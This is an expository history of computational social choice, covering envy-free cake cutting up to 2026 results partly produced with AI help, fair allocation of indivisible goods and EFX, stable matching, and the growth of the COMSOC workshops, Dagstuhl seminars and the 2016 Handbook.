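Later researchers built on Ann's position and would say that she dominates Carl. One person dominates another if they would not envy the other even if the other received all the undivided cake. With more people, the difficulty is always the leftover cake. Handing out most of a cake without envy is easy, and repeating the process shrinks the remainder without using it up. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the first envy-free procedure for any number of people in 1995. It always ends, but the number of questions it may require has no limit that depends only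 on the number of people.

In 2016 Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found an envy-free procedure for dividing a cake that has a limit on the number of steps. It hands out cake until the people split into two groups, where no one in the first would envy anyone in the second even if that person got all the remaining cake. The first group then leaves, and the second divides the remainder by the same method. The process ends because the group shrinks each time. Aziz, Brandt and colleagues call the result surprising, because experts had believed that no such procedure existed.

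The upper limit is a tower of six *n*'s, in which *n* is raised to the power *n*, that *n* to the power *n*, and so on. For five people, the top three 5s alone make a number with 2,185 digits, and there are three more 5s beneath it. Procaccia's theorem of 2009 gives a lower limit on the order of *n*² questions, which shows that avoiding envy takes more questions than proportional division. For years little more was known about the gap between these limits, apart from Georgy Sokolov's 2023 improvement of the upper limit to roughly *n* to the power 8*n*², which is still 10⁸⁰⁰ for ten people.

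The gap closed between September and December 2026, with AI systems contributing at several stages. In *Cutting Down the Tower*, Ye and Bai (2026) started from a complete protocol devised by ChatGPT that needed roughly 2 to the power 2*n*² questions. They found that it stored exponentially many partial divisions when a polynomial number is enough. If only a few of the stored divisions can help a given pair of people, their procedure discards those divisions and deals with the pair in another way. This reduced the maximum number of questions to 2*ⁿ* times a fixed power of *n*. In October, Psomas (2026) gave a somewhat slower procedure with a short, elementary proof in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*. The same month, in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) made the expected number of questions polynomial by letting the procedure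 make random choices. Every division it returns is envy-free, and only the number of questions depends on chance.

*A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz 2026) removed the randomness in November. Aziz describes the work as an intensive collaboration with ChatGPT and Claude. Earlier procedures were slow at trimming pieces so that everyone gets one without envy, because they searched through the possible orders of people and pieces. Aziz's procedure keeps every way of assigning the pieces as a candidate, about 3.6 million for ten people and ten pieces. It asks one shared set of questions for all of them and takes the median of the resulting estimates. Either a test confirms the median or at least half the candidates drop out, so ten people need at most 22 rounds. The proof checker Lean has verified his main theorem.

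*Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2 December 2026) settled how many questions an envy-free procedure must ask if it makes no random choices. The number grows as *n*³ for *n* people, and no such procedure can do better by more than a constant factor, even if everyone's tastes are almost uniform. Eleven people contributed, including Aziz, Mackenzie and Procaccia. The website that published the paper labels the text as primarily AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts".

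| Date | Result | Questions for *n* people |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Brams and Taylor | no limit in terms of *n* |
| 2016 | Aziz and Mackenzie | tower of six *n*'s |
| 2023 | Sokolov | about *n* to the power 8*n*² |
| September 2026 | Ye and Bai | 2*ⁿ* times a power of *n* |
| October 2026 | Mackenzie and Suzuki | about *n*³⁰ on average |
| November 2026 | Aziz | order of *n*⁶ log *n* |
| December 2026 | Ye | order of *n*³, which is optimal |

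### From auctions to agents that trade

Brandt and colleagues trace the computational study of goods that cannot be divided, such as houses, paintings and landing slots, to combinatorial auctions, which economists began to study in the 1980s. An airline, for example, has little use for a take-off slot without a landing slot, so it bids for the two together. The auctioneer accepts the set of non-overlapping bids that brings in the most money, and finding that set is NP-hard.

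Researchers on software agents studied how to allocate resources without an auctioneer. In multi-agent resource allocation, each program starts with some resources and trades with others. Tuomas Sandholm showed in the 1990s that such trading can reach the highest total value without central control, and Endriss, Maudet and their colleagues later worked out which kinds of deal are needed. When programs can pay each other, a deal can leave everyone involved better off exactly when it raises their total value. Each deal therefore raises the total, so trading must eventually stop, and it can stop only when no deal of any kind would raise the total further.

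The guarantee fails if deals are too simple. Suppose one agent owns a left shoe and another the right shoe, each worth 1 to its owner, and a third agent values the pair at 10 but a single shoe at nothing. Selling the third agent one shoe would lower the total value from 2 to 1, so no two agents will make that trade. Only a deal among all three gets the shoes to the third agent.

A high total value is not necessarily fair, since one agent may get everything. The 2006 survey therefore also compared other ways of judging an allocation, such as the value that the worst-off agent gets, the product of everyone's values and the absence of envy. Michel Lemaître, who co-wrote the survey, had worked on sharing the use of an Earth observation satellite among the organisations that paid for it. With indivisible goods, an envy-free allocation often does not exist, and it can be hard to find out whether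 one does. Two people who value everything alike can share without envy only if the goods can be split into two sets of equal value. Deciding whether they can is the partition problem, which was also used to show that weighted manipulation is hard.

### Weaker standards of fairness

Researchers responded by adopting slightly weaker standards of fairness. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if, whenever one person envies another, removing some single good from the envied share would end the envy. It is envy-free up to any good, or EFX, if removing any single good, even the least valuable, would end the envy. A person's maximin share is the most they could be sure of getting if they divided the goods into as many bundles as there are people and then received the worst bundle.

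Ann and Ben inherit a car, a piano and a lamp, and both value them at 60, 30 and 10 points. Each has a maximin share of 40, because the most even division puts the car on one side and the piano and lamp on the other. Someone must get the car, and the other person will be envious. If Ann gets it, there are four possibilities:

| Ann's goods | Ben's goods | Points | Envy-free up to one good | EFX | Ben gets his maximin share | Product |
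|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Piano, lamp | 60 and 40 | yes | yes | yes | 2,400 |
| Car, lamp | Piano | 70 and 30 | yes | no | no | 2,100 |
| Car, piano | Lamp | 90 and 10 | no | no | no | 900 |
| Everything | Nothing | 100 and 0 | no | no | no | 0 |

The second row shows how weak the first standard is. If Ann's car is removed, she has only a lamp, which Ben doesn't envy, so the allocation meets that standard. If the lamp is removed instead, Ben still prefers the car to his piano, so the allocation is not EFX.

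The first standard can always be met, as Richard Lipton and three colleagues showed in 2004. Their method hands out the goods one at a time, each to someone whom nobody envies. If everybody is envied, there must be a circle of people in which each envies the next. Everyone in the circle then takes the share they envy, and this is repeated until there is somebody whom nobody envies. Any envy that arises later comes from the last good added to a share, so removing that good ends it. The economist Eric Budish, who studied how to allocate places on university courses, formulated both this standard and the maximin share in a 2011 article.

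Two people can always both get their maximin shares, since one can divide the goods as evenly as possible and let the other choose. Procaccia and Junxing Wang showed in 2014 that this is sometimes impossible for three or more people, but that everyone can always get at least two-thirds of their maximin share. Later researchers raised the fraction to slightly more than three-quarters.

### Spliddit and the product rule

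In November 2014 Procaccia and Jonathan Goldman, at Carnegie Mellon University, opened Spliddit, a website where people could use fair division methods to divide rent, goods or credit. To share goods, each user divided 1,000 points among them. The first version looked for an envy-free allocation. If none existed, it looked for a proportional one, and failing that, for one that gave everyone their maximin share. Among the allocations that met the best achievable standard, it chose the one with the highest point total.

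In January 2016 a user who was about to divide inherited furniture with his brothers reported an odd result. When three people each valued five goods at 200 points apiece, the site gave one person three goods and the others one each. This result followed the site's rules. No allocation was envy-free or proportional, and everyone's maximin share was 200 points, or one good, because any division into three bundles leaves some bundle with at most one. Every allocation also had the same total value, so the method did not favor the obvious division of two, two and one.

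Multiplying the points gives a reason to choose the obvious division, since its product is 400 × 400 × 200, or 32 million, and the other's is 600 × 200 × 200, or 24 million. John Nash had used such a product in his 1950 theory of bargaining, and economists call it Nash welfare. Ioannis Caragiannis, David Kurokawa, Moulin, Procaccia, Nisarg Shah and Wang explained in a 2016 paper why choosing the division with the highest product is fair, and Spliddit switched to that rule. The paper won the 2023 Kalai Prize, according to the University of Illinois' *The Mathematics of Impossible Fairness*.

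"The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare" (2016) proved that if values are additive, meaning that a share is worth the sum of its parts, an allocation that maximizes the product of people's values for their own shares is always envy-free up to one good. Suppose instead that Ben would still envy Ann whichever single good she lost. Among Ann's goods, pick the one for which she loses the fewest points for each point Ben would gain. It makes up no larger a fraction of her share by her valuation than by his. Say that Ben thinks it is a quarter of her share. Ann then loses at most a quarter of her points by giving it up. Ben would still envy the rest of her share, so his own share plus this good is worth less to him than all that Ann had. The good is therefore more than a quarter of his new total, and receiving it multiplies his points by more than 4/3. Ann's points are multiplied by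 at least 3/4, so the product rises, which is impossible if it was already at its maximum.

The rule is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other allocation would be better for someone and worse for nobody, since any such allocation would have a higher product. Doubling all of one person's points does not change the result, because it doubles every product. If someone must go without, the rule first gives something to as many people as possible. Computing the result is NP-hard, because when two people have identical values it requires finding the most even split of the goods, which is itself NP-hard. But the lists of goods that families enter are short enough for ordinary optimisation software.

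This result depends on additive values. A valuation is called submodular if a good never adds more value as the share grows, just as a second car is usually worth less to a family than the first. Under submodular valuations, there may be no allocation that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good. For two people with such valuations who gain from every extra good, Teh (2026) showed in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* that such an allocation always exists with up to seven goods but may not exist with eight.

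### Envy-freeness up to any good

Caragiannis and his co-authors also proposed EFX, but could not determine whether an EFX allocation always exists. Caragiannis calls EFX "the property that we have that is closest to fairness" in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026). Procaccia has said that the existence question succeeded envy-free cake cutting as the biggest problem in fair division.

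For ten years most results were positive but partial. By 2024 researchers had a full proof for three people with additive values, and in 2025 another group extended it to any number of people, as long as they have at most three different sets of values between them. Then, in *A Counterexample to EFX* (2026), Akrami, Mayorov and colleagues found a case with three people and eight goods in which no EFX allocation exists. Whether an allocation is EFX depends only on how each person ranks the 256 possible bundles, so they could write a logical formula that is true exactly when a set of rankings rules out all 6,561 allocations. They then used a satisfiability solver to search for such rankings. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (2026) contains examples that are more symmetrical and that a person can check by hand.

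These counterexamples do not use additive values, the kind that Spliddit's users entered. For additive values, it was still unknown in November 2026 whether an EFX allocation of goods always exists for four or more people. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) proves that an EFX allocation of chores, which people want to avoid, does not always exist for four or more people.

| What people share | Values | Does an EFX allocation always exist? |
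|---|---|---|
| Goods, two people | any | yes |
| Goods, three people | additive | yes |
| Goods, four or more people | additive | open, but yes for four people and at most nine goods |
| Goods, three or more people | submodular | no |
| Chores, three people | additive | open |
| Chores, four or more people | additive | no |

Whether an EFX allocation must exist also depends on the number of goods. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) reports that, if adding a good never lowers a share's value, an EFX allocation always exists when there are at most three more goods than people. With three or more people, one may not exist once there are at least five more goods than people, which leaves the case of four more undecided.

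Researchers have also weakened the standard by a percentage. The best general guarantee for additive goods, in *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026), is that each person values their own share at 64.77 per cent or more of anyone else's after any one good is removed from the other share. For any percentage above two-thirds, *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) gives an example with four people and nine goods in which no Pareto optimal allocation reaches it. The product rule is Pareto optimal, so it cannot guarantee more than two-thirds.

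Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* sets the open case as a challenge for AI, asking for a table of whole-number values for at least four people that admits no EFX allocation. A proposed answer is easy to check. A counterexample with four people needs at least ten goods, and a computer can go through all 1,048,576 ways of sharing ten goods among them in moments. The challenge may have no solution, because an EFX allocation may always exist.

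### Matching

Matching pairs people with one another, or with places, when both sides have preferences. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley solved the basic problem in 1962. Three junior doctors and three hospitals with one post each can serve as an example:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | City | County | Coast |
| Jon | City | Coast | County |
| Kim | County | City | Coast |
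| City hospital | Kim | Jon | Ivy |
| County hospital | Ivy | Kim | Jon |
| Coast hospital | Ivy | Jon | Kim |

Each doctor applies to their first choice. A hospital provisionally keeps the best applicant it has seen so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Ivy and Jon both apply to City, which keeps Jon, while Kim applies to County. Ivy then applies to County, which prefers her to Kim and rejects Kim. Kim then applies to City, which prefers Kim to Jon and rejects Jon, who gets a post at Coast.

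The result is stable, which means that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Jon, for example, would rather be at City, but City turned him down for someone it prefers, and a hospital replaces a doctor only with one it likes better. If the hospitals had made their first decisions final, Ivy would have ended up at Coast and Kim at County, although Ivy and County would have preferred each other. The procedure is also fast because no doctor applies to the same hospital twice, so *n* doctors and *n* hospitals need at most *n*² applications.

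Computational social choice includes Gale and Shapley's work because it uses an algorithm to turn individual preferences into a collective outcome. It appeared almost thirty years before the work of Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. Brandt and colleagues name it as a possible starting point for the field, and add that the algorithm also specifies who must communicate what to whom. Small changes to the problem can make it harder. If some doctors are couples who want posts near each other, there may be no stable matching, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

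Matching already had a research community before computational social choice got its name. A clearing house had assigned American junior doctors to hospitals since the early 1950s, and the economist Alvin Roth found in 1984 that its method was essentially Gale and Shapley's. Roth later helped to redesign it, and economists also designed systems that assign pupils to schools and arrange kidney exchanges between patient-donor pairs. Roth and Shapley shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2012. Computer scientists who work on matching have had their own workshop series, MATCH-UP, since 2008.

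Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Social Choice: Research & Development*, leave matching out of their definition of computational social choice, though they acknowledge that some of their colleagues include it. Their reason is that applied work on matching comes largely from independent communities and has been driven much more by concrete problems and working systems. They want the rest of the field to treat that work as a role model.

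## The Amsterdam workshop of 2006 and the meetings that followed

In 2006 Ulle Endriss, of the University of Amsterdam, and Jérôme Lang, then in Toulouse, invited papers for the first International Workshop on Computational Social Choice (COMSOC). The sixteen topics in the *2nd Call for Papers* included fair division and cake cutting, but not matching. Most of the others came from groups that had begun studying collective decisions in the previous fifteen years. These topics included the complexity of voting rules, negotiation among software agents, preferences over combinations of options, ranking systems for the web and the use of logic to verify social procedures.

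Endriss and Lang explained why they wanted a new meeting on the workshop's website, in COMSOC's *What is Computational Social Choice?* Game theorists and computer scientists already worked together and had made progress on combinatorial auctions and electronic commerce, but there was no "forum that specifically addresses issues in social choice theory". Game theory studies what self-interested people will do under given rules, while social choice theory studies which rules and outcomes a group should want. A researcher with a theorem about Dodgson's rule could present it to complexity theorists or artificial intelligence researchers, but neither audience had come to hear about voting.

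The organisers hoped to bring together computer scientists interested in social choice, researchers who used social choice to organise software agents, logicians who studied social procedures, and social choice theorists. The call went out on a mailing list for artificial intelligence researchers, and Gajdos (2006), an economist on the programme committee, announced the workshop through the economics publisher AccessEcon.

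COMSOC's *Programme Committee* lists fifteen members. They included John Bartholdi and Olivier Hudry, who had both written in 1989 on the difficulty of computing group decisions, and the later complexity researchers Edith Hemaspaandra, Jörg Rothe and Vincent Conitzer. The other members included several logicians, the philosopher Christian List and the game theorist Hans Peters.

Endriss reports in *The 1st international workshop on computational social choice* that the committee accepted 38 of 48 submissions. Eighty people from fourteen countries met for three days from 6 December 2006 at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. Ten of the countries were in Europe, and the others were Canada, Israel, New Zealand and the United States. Sponsorship from the institute, the Dutch Research Council, a research project called BRICKS and the Belgian-Dutch Association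 for Artificial Intelligence paid for well-known speakers and kept the fees low.

### Five invited talks

Only one of the five invited speakers, Francesca Rossi of Padua, talked mainly about combining preferences. She considered people who cannot compare some options. Someone looking for a flat may be unable to say whether a cheap one far from work is better or worse than an expensive one nearby, which is different from finding them equally good. Arrow's voters may be indifferent between two candidates, but they can always compare them. Rossi also discussed cases where the ranking is uncertain.

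Harrie de Swart of Tilburg spoke about forming governments and about software that finds stable ones. Suppose any two of three parties have a majority. Party A would rather govern with B than with C, B with C than with A, and C with A than with B. If A and B form a government, B would leave A for C, which would accept because it would otherwise be in opposition. C would then leave B for A, and A would leave C for B. No government is stable, because the parties' preferences form a cycle, much like the majorities in the Condorcet paradox.

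Two speakers discussed problems that involve payments. Noam Nisan of Jerusalem introduced algorithmic mechanism design, the design of rules that give people no reason to lie and that a computer can apply quickly. These aims can conflict. In an auction of many identical items, finding the most valuable allocation can be NP-hard, so an auctioneer may settle for a nearly best one. But the Clarke tax is guaranteed to remove the reason to lie only if the auctioneer finds the best allocation. Boi Faltings of Lausanne asked how a group could keep the money from such taxes without giving its members new reasons to lie. Ephrati and Rosenschein had met the same difficulty in 1991 and proposed paying the taxes to outsiders.

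Steven Brams of New York, co-author of the 1995 envy-free procedure, compared ways of cutting a cake that are both fair and efficient. The contributed talks dealt more with voting, from the complexity of voting rules to simulations of elections. Endriss writes that all four communities attended and presented work, and he also mentions philosophers and psychologists. He gives no figures for each discipline, so the balance between them is unclear.

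### The name

According to Brandt and colleagues in the Handbook, the announcement of the Amsterdam workshop was the first text to use "computational social choice" explicitly to define a research area. Endriss and Lang, two of the chapter's five authors, were in a good position to know, but they were also describing their own announcement. Even if the claim is right, somebody may have used the phrase earlier in passing or to describe a single paper. The University of Rochester's project on "Computational Social Choice Theory" lists a paper from 2005, but its page may have received that title later.

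Endriss and Lang also helped to spread the name. They wrote the short introduction that classified the field in 2007 with two others, and Endriss cited it when he defined the subject in his report on the workshop. Other organisers took longer to adopt the name for their events. Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, held seminars called "Computational Issues in Social Choice" in 2007, "Computational Foundations of Social Choice" in 2010 and "Computation and Incentives in Social Choice" in 2012. The first seminar there with "Computational Social Choice" in its title was in 2015.

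### Rival starting dates

Felix Brandt, a computer scientist in Munich, has co-written four texts that suggest different start dates for the field. In *Computational Foundations of Social Choice* (2010), Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues described its research community as "currently forming". The Handbook puts the field's formation in the early 2000s. In *Computational Social Choice at a Glance* (2017), Lang, Endriss and colleagues write that the community grew from a handful of enthusiasts to hundreds of researchers over two decades, which would put its start at about 1997. Brandt and colleagues subtitled their 2019 survey *The First Ten Years and Beyond*, which fits a start in 2006.

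Most of these are loose phrases, and nobody should read them as competing theories. But the Handbook also discusses how hard it is to choose a date, and the candidates it mentions depend on different ideas of what a field is:

| Date | Event | What a field needs, on this view |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–62 | Dubins and Spanier publish the moving-knife procedure, and Gale and Shapley their matching algorithm | A result that belongs to the subject as later researchers define it |
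| 1989 | Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick publish the first hardness proofs for voting | A question that researchers ask deliberately |
| 2006 | The first workshop takes place under the new name | People who regard one another as colleagues |

The case for the earliest date is that both procedures are recognisably algorithms, but so are much older ones. Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan philosopher, proposed electing an abbess through one-to-one contests between the candidates, and his method may have been Copeland's rule. A clerk can also follow Borda's rule quickly. If a fast procedure for making a collective decision is enough to mark the start of the field, the field is at least seven hundred years old, and the date does not help explain why computer scientists took it up.

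The argument for dating the field to 1989 is that later work on winner determination, manipulation and control grew out of the papers by Bartholdi and his colleagues. The exact year is a little arbitrary, since some French and German work on computing group rankings was older. A more serious objection is that hardly anyone built on the papers for a decade. A few people had answered a question and put it aside, which did not yet make a field with its own students, meetings and disagreements.

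The 2006 workshop attracted 48 submissions, so researchers must already have been working on the subject. The call also invited recently published papers, so some of these may have been older than the announcement. But the researchers did not necessarily know one another's work. The organisers of the 2007 Dagstuhl seminar listed making participants "aware of a commonality of interests across different disciplines" among their achievements, which suggests that the community had not formed years before. A history of the ideas should therefore start in 1989 and a history of the community in 2006, because until then its members had no common name and no regular place to meet.

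### Ten editions

The workshop takes place every two years, apart from a longer gap during the pandemic. COMSOC lists the first nine editions, and Chen (2025), in *COMSOC 2025*, announced the tenth:

| Edition | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amsterdam | 6–8 December 2006 |
| 2 | Liverpool | 2–5 September 2008 |
| 3 | Düsseldorf | 13–16 September 2010 |
| 4 | Kraków | 11–13 September 2012 |
| 5 | Pittsburgh | 23–25 June 2014 |
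| 6 | Toulouse | 22–24 June 2016 |
| 7 | Troy, New York | 25–27 June 2018 |
| 8 | Haifa and online | 7–10 June 2021 |
| 9 | Beersheba | 3–5 July 2023 |
| 10 | Vienna | 17–19 September 2025 |

The organisers skipped 2020 and held the eighth edition partly online in 2021, so the workshop now falls in odd years. It has been held in cities where its members worked, such as Düsseldorf (Rothe), Kraków (Piotr Faliszewski), Pittsburgh (Ariel Procaccia), Haifa (Reshef Meir), Beersheba (Omer Lev) and Vienna (Jiehua Chen). A steering committee invites bids and tries to balance places convenient for Europeans and North Americans against places where the community could grow. So far the workshop has been held six times in Europe and twice each in the United States and Israel, but never in East Asia, Australasia, Africa or Latin America.

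The workshop has hardly grown. Chen's *Call for bids to host COMSOC 2027* (2026) gives the usual attendance as about 100, against 80 in Amsterdam, with 40 to 60 contributed papers. Vienna had 33 contributed talks, fewer than the 38 in 2006, because the schedule in COMSOC's *Program* placed them one after another over three days so that everyone could hear them all. Many other authors presented posters, and COMSOC has put 37 of the poster papers online. The programme committee has grown much faster. The poster for COMSOC's *10th International Workshop on Computational Social Choice* lists 62 members, including the chairs. Four of the 62 (Endriss, Lang, Maudet and Rothe) had served in 2006.

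The topics have changed too. The call for Vienna included matching, which was not on the 2006 list, and one of the two chairs, Péter Biró, specializes in it. Other new topics were participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, and liquid democracy, in which voters can pass their votes to someone they trust. All eight talks on the last afternoon concerned decisions with several winners, such as electing a committee or choosing projects to fund. Two of the sixteen topics in 2006 were about logic, and neither appears in the 2025 list. Logicians were one of the four communities the workshop had set out to attract. They could still submit papers, since both lists were only examples.

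In March 2026, Chen called for bids to host the eleventh edition between about May and September 2027. The steering committee aims to choose a location at least eighteen months in advance, but the bid deadline of 15 June was too late to meet that aim.

### Keeping the workshop open

COMSOC's steering committee normally consists of the chairs of the two previous editions. Its guidelines, *Steering Committee*, call for an "interdisciplinary, informal, and inclusive event". The organisers must not define the topics narrowly, and they should accept work from newcomers as well as established researchers. A dedicated committee gives authors detailed comments on their papers. Fees must be very low, so every host has to find sponsors.

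The most important of these rules is that COMSOC does not compete with conferences that publish formal proceedings. In 2006 Endriss and Lang invited "original or recently published work" and collected the accepted papers in informal notes, with printed copies for participants. According to the call for Vienna, the workshop still has no formal proceedings, so authors can submit papers that are under review or already published elsewhere. The papers from all ten editions are online, but they do not count as publications.

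Because COMSOC has no formal proceedings, researchers can present work there and still publish it elsewhere, which suits the habits of the different disciplines. Computer scientists treat a paper in the proceedings of a selective conference as a finished publication, and Brandt and colleagues note that much of the field's work appears in this form. Economists mainly publish in journals, which are usually reluctant to accept work that has already appeared. If COMSOC had formal proceedings, an economist who presented a new result there might have trouble publishing it in an economics journal, and a computer scientist would have to choose between COMSOC and one of the big artificial intelligence conferences, whose proceedings carry more prestige.

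Because of this rule, a COMSOC paper does little for a young researcher's career, and acceptance is weaker evidence of its quality than at a conference that rejects most papers. The workshop depends on people who want to talk to one another, and those conversations are the only grounds for asking a university to pay for the trip.

The rule does not guarantee a balanced audience either. Chen's call lists four events whose dates the next host should try to avoid, all of them conferences on artificial intelligence, software agents or the overlap between economics and computing. The list is explicitly partial, but it gives an idea of where the steering committee expects participants to be for the rest of the summer. The invited speakers in Vienna came from a more even mix of fields. The computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn spoke about dividing indivisible goods, the economist Axel Ockenfels about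 how people's actual behaviour should affect the design of markets, and the mathematician Moon Duchin about the use of graph algorithms in lawsuits over American electoral districts.

Some hosts have added a day to the programme. The 2008 and 2010 hosts offered introductory tutorials on the day before the workshop, and in 2016 companies that used methods for collective decisions presented their work. More than half of the participants attended these extra days.

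### Seminars at Dagstuhl

Schloss Dagstuhl, a country house in south-western Germany, hosts week-long seminars for about forty invited researchers. Its first seminar on computational social choice, *Computational Issues in Social Choice*, took place in October 2007, ten months after the Amsterdam workshop. The 44 participants included eight of the fifteen members of the Amsterdam programme committee and three of the workshop's five invited speakers. Most participants were computer scientists. Gajdos, List and Hans Peters, who had brought economics, philosophy and game theory to the committee, did not attend.

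The organisers mentioned several new directions for research. One was automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for a rule that suits a particular case. If the designer knows that only some preferences can occur, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem may not apply, and a program may find a strategyproof rule that nobody would have thought of. Another was false-name-proofness. A rule has this property if nobody can gain by voting several times under invented identities, which is easy to do online. Plurality lacks it because one person with enough accounts can elect anyone.

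The 2010 seminar also had 44 participants, but only half were computer scientists, and the rest came from economics, operations research, mathematics and political science. Dagstuhl seminars are by invitation, so these proportions reflect whom the organisers wanted to bring together and are poor evidence about the field as a whole. The five organisers included the economist Jean-François Laslier and the mathematician William Zwicker. There were 34 talks and about ten five-minute presentations, and the most common themes were manipulation, approval voting, cake cutting, tournaments and abstention. The organisers planned a special issue of *Mathematical Social Sciences*, a journal that classical social choice theorists also read.

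Later seminars turned to practical questions. Schloss Dagstuhl reports that the 2015 meeting, with 41 researchers from 18 countries, focused on "lower stakes, higher frequency" group decisions. Methods for electing parliaments or allocating donated organs rest on assumptions that fail in everyday settings. For example, people may be willing to rank eight candidates for parliament every few years, but few will rank forty restaurants before every lunch. The next seminars covered voting beyond simple majorities in 2017, applications in 2019 and participatory democracy in 2022.

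The eighth seminar, *Societal Impact of Computational Social Choice*, ran from 28 September to 2 October 2025. Lackner, Mattei and colleagues report that it had 41 participants from eleven countries, and that computational social choice was the main research area for most of them. A good number had never specialised in another field, whereas in 2010 the organisers had described their guests by the disciplines they came from. Eight people attended both the first and the eighth seminars: Sylvain Bouveret, Brandt, Edith Elkind, Endriss, Lang, Nicolas Maudet, Arkadii Slinko and Toby Walsh. A working group at the 2025 seminar drafted the call for more applied research that Baumeister, Berker and colleagues published in 2026.

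Théo Delemazure and Lang ran a small experiment at the 2025 seminar on approval voting, in which voters mark every option they find acceptable. The participants voted on which desserts to serve. Half of them voted first on six desserts and then on twelve, and the other half did the reverse. As Delemazure and Lang had expected, people set a lower standard for approval when there were fewer desserts. They plan to repeat the experiment with more voters, who will presumably know less about voting theory.

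The next seminar, in July 2027, will cover how to find out people's preferences, and its organisers hope to attract economists as well as computer scientists.

### Networks, courses and online meetings

Continuing cooperation between workshops and seminars needed money for travel and training, much of which came from European programmes. One early project was part of LogICCC, a European research programme on logic. LogICCC (2011) reports that the project's Amsterdam group applied logic to several areas of social choice theory, and that its researchers published in journals of mathematical logic, artificial intelligence, theoretical computer science and philosophy. In May 2011 six researchers, including Endriss, Lang and Rossi, presented the field at a European conference on future technologies in Budapest.

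The largest network was COST Action IC1205, which ran from 2012 to 2016. COST is a European organisation that pays for researchers to meet and visit one another, but generally not for the research itself. Thirty-two European countries took part, along with institutions in seven others. COST lists eight partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United States, including the University of Rochester, Carnegie Mellon and Duke, where much of the American work had taken place. The network had four working groups, on voting, fair division, the merging of information and matching. Matching had not been on the first workshop's list of topics six years earlier.

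The network held seven general meetings, from Oxford in 2013 to Toulouse in 2016, and an annual summer school. According to COST Action IC1205's *San Sebastián 2016*, the last school had 56 trainees and seven teachers, who covered the subject from the perspectives of economics, mathematics and computer science. Endriss and Lang, who had organised the first workshop ten years earlier, were among the school's organisers. The network also paid for research visits, helped to organise the 2016 meeting of the Society for Social Choice and Welfare, the classical theorists' association, and published a free book, *Trends in Computational Social Choice*, in 2017.

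Regular university courses taught many more students than the summer schools, which could reach only a few dozen a year. Endriss began teaching computational social choice in Amsterdam in 2007, and COMSOC lists fifteen years up to 2024 in which he gave the course. Brandt has taught it in Munich since 2010. Others teach the subject in Warsaw, Toronto and Delhi and at Stanford, and Procaccia teaches a course at Harvard called "Optimized Democracy". In the 1990s, students who wanted to work on the complexity of voting had no such courses and had to seek out one of a handful of researchers and read their papers.

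The field also has a monthly online seminar. Its second session had 142 participants, according to the COMSOC Seminar, which is more than usually travel to the workshop. The seminar meets at nine in the morning in New York and three in the afternoon in Paris, which is the middle of the night in Sydney. Classical social choice theorists have a separate online series, with two talks a month.

The community's website holds the workshop papers and lists doctoral theses, data sets, software and related events. Many of these events now serve only part of the field. Fair division has had its own annual workshop at a large artificial intelligence conference since 2023, and two other series connect social choice with machine learning and with the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence. Almost all the specialised workshops on the list are attached to computer science conferences. The main exception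 among the regular meetings is the Society for Social Choice and Welfare's meeting, which is older than the field and takes place in the years when COMSOC does not.

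## What the 2016 Handbook gathered and left out

By 2012 the field had workshops, seminars and courses, but newcomers still had to piece the subject together from conference papers and the journals of several disciplines. Five regulars at these meetings, Felix Brandt, Vincent Conitzer, Ulle Endriss, Jérôme Lang and Ariel Procaccia, set out to cover it in one volume. Cambridge University Press published their *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* in April 2016, with nineteen chapters by 36 authors, including the editors, and a foreword by the economist Hervé Moulin. Lang and colleagues wrote a year later that they had wanted to celebrate the field's achievements and make them accessible to newcomers from computer science, mathematics and economics.

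The project took more than four years. Brandt and colleagues asked for outlines by January 2013 and finished chapters by the end of November 2014. They limited each chapter to 25 pages, excluding references, and set common conventions. For example, "agent" and "voter" could mean the same thing, and a voting rule could return several tied winners unless an author specified otherwise. Some results came too late to include, such as the first envy-free cake-cutting procedure with a limit on its number of steps, which appeared in the same year as the book.

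Brandt and colleagues thank 39 reviewers, 22 of whom wrote none of the chapters. They call the book truly interdisciplinary because many reviewers and some authors came from other fields, particularly economics. That description fits the reviewers better than the 36 authors, only two of whom, William Thomson and Bettina Klaus, gave an economics department or faculty as their address.

### Moulin's foreword

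In his foreword to the Handbook by Brandt and colleagues, Moulin presents the field as a meeting of two mathematical methods, algorithms and axioms. Algorithms are as old as mathematics, while the axiomatic method dates from David Hilbert's work in the late nineteenth century. In the modern social sciences, however, axioms came first, with Arrow in 1951. Moulin credits the field's researchers with starting an intense dialogue between economists who study which rules are desirable and computer scientists "poised to test the computational complexity of these mechanisms".

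Moulin's description suggests that computer scientists mainly examined rules other people had invented. The editors give them a larger role, saying that they reopened the old problem of collective choice from scratch, asked new types of question and so arguably helped to revive social choice theory. The work on manipulation fits Moulin's description, since it mostly tested existing rules. Moulin's own work with five computer scientists on the product rule, which Spliddit adopted, fits the editors' description better.

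Moulin lists the problems that the authors treat together: choosing a public outcome, dividing private goods, matching, ranking on the Internet and forming coalitions. He concedes that their weights are unequal. The page counts of the chapters that Brandt and colleagues collected bear him out:

| Part | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | 20 |
| Voting | 9 | 236 |
| Fair allocation | 3 | 70 |
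| Coalition formation | 3 | 64 |
| Additional topics | 3 | 76 |

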